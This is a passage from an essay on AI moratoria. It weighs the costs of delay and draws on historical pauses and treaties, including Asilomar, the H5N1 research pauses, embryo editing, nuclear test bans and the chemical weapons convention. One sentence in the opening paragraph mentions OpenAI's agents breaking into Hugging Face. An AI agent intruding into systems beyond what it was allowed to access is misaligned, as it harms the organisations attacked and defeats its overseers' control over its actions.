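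Resilience has a practical advantage over a moratorium, because a country can strengthen its own defences without waiting for China or anyone else. Better-protected hospitals and power grids are useful whoever builds the attacking AI. The case for resilience is weaker where an attacker can act without waiting for organisations to change, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Institutions also take time to adapt, so people who want resilience may also want AI development to slow down. Altman gave this reason in a podcast interview quoted by Axios, saying that OpenAI might have to slow down to let society "harden around some of these new capability levels".

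Every year of delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, analysed this loss in 2026 from the standpoint of people now alive. As Carlsmith explains the argument, safe superintelligence might greatly lengthen and improve human lives, so people who die during a moratorium would miss those gains. On this argument, delay is worthwhile only while it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe faster than people die of other causes, even if that risk starts at 99%. Bostrom concludes that people now alive would benefit from a slowdown of a few years at most, but not from one lasting a decade.

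Carlsmith weighs the AI risk that a moratorium could remove against the deaths and other catastrophes that superintelligence could prevent. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other sources, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at 0.1%. Even if superintelligence eliminated both dangers, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. If the first year of a moratorium cut that risk from 20% to 15%, delay would be well worth it. If the tenth year cut it from 3% to 2.8%, a person who cared only about people now alive should want to resume development, while one who gave most weight to future generations should want to wait.

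Bostrom uses a higher yearly death rate, 2.5%, which more than triples the estimated harm of delay to people now alive. Both calculations assume that superintelligence would almost eliminate death. People who expect less from it, as Kapoor and colleagues probably do, should expect delay to do less harm, though they may also see less danger to justify delaying.

Carlsmith favours building the means to restrain AI development and using them when safety requires it. He thinks that by controlling compute, a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, and that those early years would be the most valuable for alignment research. He doubts that a ban could last for decades, because algorithms would keep improving in secret.

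He also thinks restraint could do more harm than good, by concentrating power over AI in a single project or government or by giving authoritarian states an advantage. He criticises advocates who would stop AI over a 1% risk of catastrophe, or who would resume only after something like a formal proof of safety, because a long halt exposes the world to other dangers. He rejects the view that people worried about AI should give up technical safety work and campaign only for a ban, because they would have nothing else ready if the ban failed or ended early.

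## Moratoria that scientists placed on their own research

Biologists have paused parts of their own research several times without a treaty, usually before any law required it. They paused work on recombinant DNA in 1974 and on transmissible bird flu in 2012. They have also tried to prevent the birth of gene-edited children and the creation of mirror-image organisms, though with less agreement about when that restraint should end.

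### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes, join pieces from different species and put the result into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. They mostly used *E. coli*, strains of which live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so a dangerous new gene might spread from a laboratory to the public. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the risk, and Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, later chaired a committee on it. Its eleven members included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the technique.

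In an open letter of July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment:

- building plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on) that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or to other viral DNA

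For experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria, the committee asked colleagues only to weigh their plans carefully. The moratorium would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to keep the molecules from spreading, and the committee wanted an international meeting early the next year to discuss both. It conceded that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that scientists would have to postpone or even abandon some worthwhile work.

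Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that the moratorium was "universally observed", although many scientists protested and nobody inspected laboratories. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* repeats the phrase. Berg and Maxine Singer helped organise the moratorium and the meeting that followed, so they are not neutral witnesses. But the claim is plausible for open research, because few laboratories had mastered the technique and they depended on one another for materials. Cohen, whose laboratory supplied a widely used plasmid, made recipients promise not to use it for the riskiest experiments.

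The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Time's *Doomsday* counts 134 scientists, a few lawyers and 18 reporters, while the National Library of Medicine puts the number of scientists at 150. Four of the lawyers lectured the scientists on their legal responsibilities if an accident happened.

The participants agreed that most of the work should resume, provided that the precautions matched the estimated risk of each experiment. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment and a short list of experiments that should still wait:

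| Level | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low risk | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate risk | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
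| High risk | Making an organism that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |
| Deferred | Copying DNA from highly dangerous germs; copying toxin genes; growing more than 10 litres of a culture able to make harmful products | None then available was good enough |

The table includes bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory because the participants had realised they could breed such strains. They expected these strains to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, and agreed to share them freely. The pause gave scientists time to develop a safety technology as well as rules.

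For most experiments, the stop had lasted about seven months. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, made the recommendations binding conditions of its grants in 1976, and other countries adopted similar rules. Officials relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated. By 1995, Berg and Singer report, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and good high schools taught them. The NIH guidelines were still in force in August 2026, when the agency's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and remove red tape from low-risk work.

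### What Asilomar left out

Berg and Singer note that scientists have since done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. That is weak evidence for the moratorium, because most biologists now believe the work was never very dangerous, in which case it would probably have been harmless anyway. The history is better evidence that a strict rule can loosen as knowledge improves. Many safety rules never loosen, and Berg and Singer complain that regulators still held genetically modified crops to a stricter standard than conventionally bred ones.

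Critics of Asilomar mostly object to its narrow agenda. The summary statement deals with accidents and never mentions weapons. During the 1970s the Soviet Union secretly built up a programme to genetically engineer biological weapons, and its scientists worked on making bacteria resistant to antibiotics, much like the organisms Berg's committee had feared might be created by accident. A promise among university scientists could not bind a secret military programme, so the claim that the moratorium was "universally observed" can only apply to research that other scientists could see.

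The participants warned that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems, but they left those problems for later. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The NIH guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, so companies followed them by choice.

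The public had little part in the decision. Berg and Singer say the organisers deliberately left out the ethics and law of genetic engineering because time was short and the applications were speculative. They also count it as a benefit that scientists avoided restrictive national legislation. A critic would object that the people whom a law would have restricted wrote the rules instead. *A Reset for Bioethics* (2025), a statement from the organisers of an international summit on genome editing, calls for an end to deliberation in which science and technology come first and their consequences are considered afterwards.

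In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. A board of local residents studied the question for months and recommended that the work go ahead with some extra precautions. Their recommendation was close to the scientists' own, which suggests that the organisers of Asilomar could have included more non-scientists without the research being stopped.

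Asilomar deserves its reputation for addressing the risk of accidents in university laboratories. Its narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in three days, but also makes it poor evidence of how scientists would control a technology that armies and companies already want.

### Dangerous virus research

By 2011, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. That year two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, made versions that spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A US advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* remove key details before publication, in case someone misused them.

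On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, as CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reports. They agreed not to do research that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, or to experiment with the live viruses that already spread among ferrets. The pause did not cover publication. Fouchier acknowledged that they worried governments might otherwise stop the research. NIH and the other US agencies that funded or did such work said they would comply too. As in 1974, there were no inspections, but the signatories included the scientists whose experiments had caused the alarm, and the agencies knew which projects they were paying for.

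Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, thought 60 days was too short to agree on an international plan, and he was right. In February a World Health Organization meeting recommended continuing the pause until "the relevant authorities" had clarified the safety conditions for further work. Nobody specified which authorities, or whether all of them had to agree. Dutch advisers accepted an enhanced version of the second-highest level of laboratory containment, while Canada required the highest. In October, *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012) argued that scientists with their own government's approval should restart, and that it was unreasonable to wait for every country to decide.

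The scientists' moratorium on modified H5N1 research ended in January 2013. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) describes a letter in which 40 scientists supported resuming the work in countries that had settled their safety rules. The United States had not, so US-funded scientists had to wait, while Fouchier planned to begin new experiments within weeks with European funds, according to Medical Xpress (2013). Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends* quotes his defence of going ahead without the Americans: "If this had been the Netherlands, would the U.S. wait?"

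The pause delayed the research by about a year. Fouchier and colleagues considered the delay a real loss because they wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in wild viruses. The pause also gave governments time to write rules, and some did. But the scientists who had paused their work also decided when to resume it, and they made that decision while their largest funder was still working on its policy.

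The next pause came from the U.S. government, as a funder of the research. On 17 October 2014, after a series of safety lapses in its own laboratories, it stopped releasing new money for experiments that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air (U.S. Government, 2014). Biologists call this gain-of-function research. Agency heads could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

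NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected (U.S. Government, 2014). Agencies stopped work under contract, but they could only ask scientists with existing grants to pause. Although the pause applied to three named viruses and described the forbidden result fairly exactly, NIH still had to discuss individual experiments with researchers to decide which ones it covered.

The pause was to end when officials adopted a new policy, which they planned to finish within a year. They took more than three years. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department had a framework for reviewing such experiments before funding them. A short pause can easily become a long one if its end depends on a committee finishing its work.

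A stricter review policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to end federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed with no new policy. Meanwhile, agencies had suspended 40 projects. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) notes that about half concerned tuberculosis, a treatable disease that spreads slowly.

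The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, appeared on 20 July 2026. It drops the earlier practice of listing particular germs. It prohibits federal funding for work on any biological agent if the work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven results, such as easier transmission or resistance to treatment, and could seriously harm society. A scientist whose work unexpectedly meets that description must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A single independent review body considers borderline proposals. The suspension of existing projects continues until the agencies have issued guidance and set up the new reviews.

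The policy sets no condition for lifting the prohibition, although officials must review it at least every four years. It is therefore closer to a permanent ban on funding than to a moratorium. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of such research, thinks officials could apply the wording in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) says that shutting down such broad categories of research will weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

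One of the two American approaches lists three viruses, so it misses a dangerous experiment on a fourth. The other defines restricted experiments by their results, which covers every germ but leaves a tuberculosis researcher unsure whether an ordinary drug-resistance study is legal. Scientists who cannot tell will tend to avoid the whole area, so the rule discourages far more research than officials meant to stop.

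### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting child can pass the change on to its own children. Ordinary gene therapy changes only the patient. After 2012, the gene-editing tool CRISPR made both much cheaper and easier.

Early in 2015 Edward Lanphier, who ran a gene therapy company and chaired the industry's trade group, joined several colleagues in calling on scientists to agree not to edit human reproductive cells at all. They feared that a public backlash would delay ordinary gene therapies already in trials, according to Medical Brief's *'Don’t edit the human germ line' call*. That December the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington. Its organisers said that laboratory research could continue, but that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists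 had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed on the use. They did not call this a moratorium or set up any way to enforce it.

The 2015 statement on embryo editing failed within three years. At the second summit, in Hong Kong in November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui claimed that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). A third child was born later. The public learned of the births from journalists and from He himself. Some foreign scientists had heard of his plans earlier, and some objected in private, but the 2015 statement had named nobody to receive such warnings. Leading journals did not publish his paper, but by then the children had already been born. A Chinese court, not his profession, punished him, and he served three years in prison for illegal medical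 practice, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, proposed a global moratorium in *Nature*. They wanted governments to allow no births from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and established broad agreement at home. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reports that Francis Collins, then director of NIH, strongly backed the idea, but the field was divided. The organisers of the 2018 summit had condemned He Jiankui's experiment and then called for a route towards responsible clinical trials. Both sides agreed that edited births were premature, but they disagreed about whether scientists should first develop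 that route or first ensure that nobody went ahead.

Commercial interest has made the question more urgent. In 2025 three American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were considering embryo editing for use in pregnancies, Undark (2026) reports. In May that year the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, a trade group that Lanphier had once chaired, and two scientific societies called for a ten-year global moratorium (*Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). One of the societies, ISCT (2025), argued that there was too little evidence of safety, that other treatments could soon meet most of the medical needs, and that there was no worldwide ethical agreement. All three bodies repeated the call in November, after news of the start-ups (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025).

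The calls continued in 2026. After Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University reported more precise editing of human embryos, Knoepfler (2026) asked for a temporary moratorium in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) argued against any clinical use for at least ten years, partly because edits may reach only some of an embryo's cells and unintended changes could pass to later generations.

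The members of these organisations make or study ordinary gene therapies. Their support is sincere, but they lose almost nothing from a ban on edited births and could lose a lot from another scandal. Patients have also lost little so far, because most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. A moratorium would mainly restrain the start-ups, and they have not promised to stop. Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics have closed, but the Center for Genetics and Society attributes this to money problems and internal conflict.

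### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody can make yet, would have both reversed.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. If it could live on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The group thought such an organism was at least ten years away. Some of its members had been working towards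 mirror cells and gave up that aim. The group asked funders not to pay for work towards mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. In July 2026 the United States, the largest public funder, barred federal money for creating mirror organisms by classifying it as dangerous gain-of-function research in a policy footnote. Huxiu notes that no government has banned the work by statute, and that scientists disagree about whether a ban would be right at this stage.

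It is hard to decide which steps towards a mirror cell to prohibit. Mirror molecules are already useful to chemists, partly because the body breaks them down slowly, which could make for longer-lasting drugs. A mirror ribosome, the structure that would build mirror proteins, could produce such molecules in quantity, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. A rule against finished organisms would still allow that step, while a rule against the ribosome would hold back useful chemistry and give chemists a reason to oppose it. For now, scientists are only giving up something that does not exist and that no company sells, so the moratorium's apparent success is little evidence of how it would fare once mirror cells came within reach.

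### Why some pauses held

The small number of scientists involved helped the 1974 and 2012 moratoria most. Those who could do the experiments largely knew one another, and those with the most to lose signed first. The leading laboratories' names on a letter assured everyone else that others would also hold back, which players in a stag hunt need to know before they cooperate. Thousands of laboratories can use CRISPR, and He Jiankui needed only a small team and cooperative couples, so no list of signatures could have covered everyone able to do what he did.

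Funders can replace some of that trust with deterrence. Under the U.S. Government policy of 2026, a scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current grants and up to five years of eligibility for federal money in the life sciences. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers say that their work is harmless. If audits always exposed false declarations, auditing a quarter of all declarations would deter cheating whenever the penalty was more than four times the gain. For most university biologists, losing five years of grants would easily exceed that threshold. Journals can also withhold credit for an experiment, but this is a weaker sanction because it comes only after someone has done the experiment.

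Neither sanction has much effect on a company with private investors. The 2026 policy only encourages institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures, and stopping all such research would require a new law, according to the policy. Companies also have a stronger financial reason to resist a pause. The flu researchers gave up some publications and a year of work, whereas a start-up that stops may give up its only product.

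Scientists accepted a moratorium more readily when it came with an agreed way to resume work. Berg's committee asked for a meeting within months, and the participants at Asilomar set conditions under which nearly every scientist could start again. The flu researchers first agreed to pause for 60 days, then accepted an extension with no clear end, and the agreement broke up along national lines. There has been no agreed way to resume heritable genome editing since 2015, and mirror life research could go ahead only if the evidence changed.

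Fear of government restrictions also encouraged scientists to comply. Fouchier worried that governments would step in, and many biologists in the 1970s worried about restrictive laws. Such fear gives researchers a selfish reason to observe a pause, but also a reason to keep it short and its questions narrow. It works only on people within the government's reach. The US Food and Drug Administration cannot at present review trials of embryo editing, which closes the legal route to an edited birth in the United States. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* reports that Preventive has been looking for sites abroad, including in the United Arab Emirates.

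## Bans and moratoria agreed between states

An agreement between governments can bind armies and companies, unlike a letter from scientists. Since 1945 governments have agreed to stop or ban several dangerous activities, but they have seldom let inspectors check compliance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major post-war arms treaties, apart from nuclear ones, that required verification. They are the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its parties have since abandoned.

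### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only state with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if an international body took control of nuclear technology. The offer grew out of a report by consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspectors alone could not keep states from turning civilian nuclear work to military use, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the consultants also wanted to spread these plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a large advantage by seizing the plants on its territory if the system collapsed.

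Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June, added swift punishment for violators and ruled out any veto over it, though the Soviet Union and the other four permanent members of the Security Council could normally block the Council's decisions. His plan began with a survey of nuclear raw materials, including those in the Soviet Union, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months before discussing how to enforce the ban, and the veto would remain.

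Whoever went first would take the greater risk. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, observed that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining cards were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium reserves. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Gromyko's proposed sequence was no fairer, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs while the Soviet Union kept a huge army in Europe and no inspectors were yet in place. Smaller, alternating steps would have helped only a little, because a state can replace a few scrapped bombs but cannot take back information it has revealed.

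The veto took up much of the debate but mattered less. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, whatever happened in the Security Council. But Baruch had told the American public so often that the issue was important that he had left himself little room to compromise.

On 30 December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted his recommendations by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still block them in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The combined US and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

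Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the Soviet Union would have seen any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States as a threat to its existence. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* quotes a Soviet diplomat telling one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

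Soviet leaders also saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, according to a work reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). A moratorium on frontier AI would raise the same suspicion because it would freeze an American lead. But that lead is only months, and Chinese developers already have capable models, so China would accept a much smaller disadvantage than the Soviet Union faced in 1946.

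### Nuclear testing

By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested hydrogen bombs, and radioactive fallout from open-air tests had alarmed people around the world. The three governments began talks on a test ban in Geneva on 31 October that year. Each said it would stop testing while they talked, although there was no treaty or inspection. The Soviet Union tested two more bombs in the first days of November and then stopped too.

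Experts from both sides had agreed that summer that about 180 monitoring posts could detect explosions down to about 5 kilotons, the force of 5,000 tons of TNT. American physicists then found that a country could hide a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which makes the surrounding rock shake much less. They calculated that this effect, called decoupling, could weaken the signal by a factor of as much as 300. The American government therefore wanted more inspections on Soviet soil, which Soviet leaders regarded as spying. In a 1966 test in a Mississippi salt dome, the signal was reduced by a factor of about 70, enough to make a 5-kiloton explosion look like one of roughly 70 tons.

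The talks were still going on when the Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing. It carried out its first test on 1 September and dozens more in the next two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks after the first Soviet test. Soviet leaders had some grounds for calling the moratorium weak before they ended it, because President Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, and France had tested its first bomb in 1960. But a test series that large takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have been preparing it during the negotiations.

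The moratorium stopped explosions for almost three years, but it did not forbid preparing for them, so each side had a short breakout time. Breakout time is how long a party needs to complete the forbidden activity once it abandons an agreement. An AI developer that stopped training but kept installing chips and designing its next model would be in a similar position.

The United States and the Soviet Union tried again to agree on a test ban after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought them close to war. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 avoided this disagreement by banning only nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect with its own instruments. It allowed underground tests, which would have required inspections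 to verify a ban.

The partial ban greatly reduced fallout, but it did not stop the development of new weapons. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) describes how the nuclear powers went on testing underground. Most of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place after the treaty. France and China did not sign it and continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Banning only what other states can easily detect makes an agreement possible, but it also encourages states to continue the work where it is harder to detect.

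States finished negotiating a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests in 1996. India blocked the text at the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, so supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it that September. The treaty will take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China have not done so, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because senators doubted that anyone could detect small or muffled tests.

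The treaty's supporters built its monitoring network anyway. More than 300 stations and laboratories monitor the ground, sea and air for shock waves and sample the atmosphere for radioactive material. They detected all six North Korean tests, including the first, in 2006, whose yield was less than 1 kiloton. The means of checking therefore came before a binding ban, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want the same order for AI.

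No state has openly tested a nuclear weapon since North Korea did in 2017. Hall dates China's last test to 1996 and those of India and Pakistan to 1998, and the United States last tested in 1992. President Trump put this voluntary halt in doubt in October 2025, when he ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads, and that later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary left unclear whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights.

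The experts consulted for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full nuclear tests, other nations would follow and use their own tests to catch up. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China 45, so China would learn more from further testing. The halt has lasted partly because the United States, the country best able to break it, has little to gain from doing so.

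Decoupling is still a problem more than sixty years after physicists first proposed it. On 30 September 2026, the American nuclear weapons agency announced that it had set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear blasts (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the aim was to get better at detecting a kind of test that China is allegedly conducting in secret.

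### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins for hostile purposes. It has 189 parties but no inspectors. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, though the accused state may be a permanent member with a veto.

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid weapons research among work on vaccines and medicines. The programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the story plausible.

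The programme stayed secret until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described it. In 1992, when the convention had been in force for 17 years, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites his admission as an instance of a party confessing to a violation.

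The lack of inspections also hurt the United States, which had complied. It had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were secretly continuing. American leaders had no accepted way to prove otherwise. In a stag hunt, each side cooperates only if it expects the other to, so this kind of doubt is enough to end cooperation.

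Inspectors might not have found the Soviet programme, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory use much the same equipment and a few people in a small laboratory can do important work. The convention did make biological weapons illegitimate, and no state now admits to having any. No party has withdrawn from it, Finke notes, although the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violations and Russia accuses the United States. A state that wants the weapons has less to lose by secretly breaking an uninspected ban than by leaving it. AI research would be about as easy to hide as biological research where it needs only skilled people and modest equipment, and much harder where it needs a very large data centre.

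### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors and 193 member states. Members must declare and destroy any chemical weapons and the plants that made them. They must also declare civilian plants that handle more than set quantities of certain chemicals. These chemicals are divided into three lists, with stricter rules for those that have fewer peaceful uses. The strictest list includes sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful uses, and the loosest includes phosgene, a First World War poison gas that industry now uses in large quantities to make plastics.

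Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely check these declarations. They watched the destruction of stockpiles, and they visit a selection of civilian plants, about 240 in a typical year. Eight states declared roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents between them, the largest stock of weapons that any treaty has eliminated under international supervision. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline.

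The convention provides challenge inspections for undeclared sites. Any party can demand one anywhere on another party's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and may then keep them out of the site for up to 108 hours while negotiating access with them. Three quarters of the OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection they consider frivolous or abusive.

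No state has requested a challenge inspection in the almost thirty years that the right has existed. A government that did so might have to reveal how it got its information, and might provoke a demand to inspect its own sites. If the inspectors found nothing, the request would have helped to clear the suspect. The possibility of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but probably not much after so long without one.

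Several serious violations came to light only when someone used the weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had continued to use sarin and chlorine. In September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Six months later, a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union poisoned a former Russian spy in England, and Britain blamed the Russian state.

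Inspectors have therefore been good at counting what states declare but poor at finding what they hide. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses the convention as one of its models for limiting AI training through control of chips. Declaring and counting would work quite well for chips, but an AI agreement would also have to deal with undeclared ones. A hidden data centre might change the balance of power, unlike a few tonnes of nerve agent.

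### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap gases that seemed safe, and companies used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the upper atmosphere they release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Governments signed a framework convention in 1985 that committed them mainly to research. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987 and required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments required rich countries to phase out CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

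The protocol uses trade to bring in reluctant states. Parties may not buy CFCs from non-parties or sell to them, and they restrict imports of products containing them. Suppose that staying outside saves a country 1, and that losing trade with the parties costs it 4 multiplied by their share of the world market. Joining is better once

4 × share > 1

or in other words, once the parties make up more than a quarter of the market. Every state that joins makes it more expensive for the rest to stay out. Rich countries also paid developing ones to switch. Every UN member state has joined.

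Substitutes made the controls affordable. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed controls for years, but it could expect to sell replacement chemicals once a ban created a market for them. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties agreed to reduce those as well.

The most serious known violation involved CFC-11, used mainly to make insulating foam. Countries had reported no production since 2010, so emissions should have fallen steadily as old foam and refrigerators leaked less. In May 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported in *Nature* that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. The pattern of the measurements suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

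Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had told it they used CFC-11 in foam. In 2019 another team used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, and wind models, to trace at least 40–60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. China's government inspected factories and prosecuted some producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back sharply.

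The discovery depended on a physical trace that no factory could contain, and it came about six years after the illegal emissions began. That delay was tolerable because the damage to the ozone layer was small and slow, and the companies that cheated gained some money but no power over anyone else. Six years of undetected work on frontier AI would span several generations of models.

### Whaling

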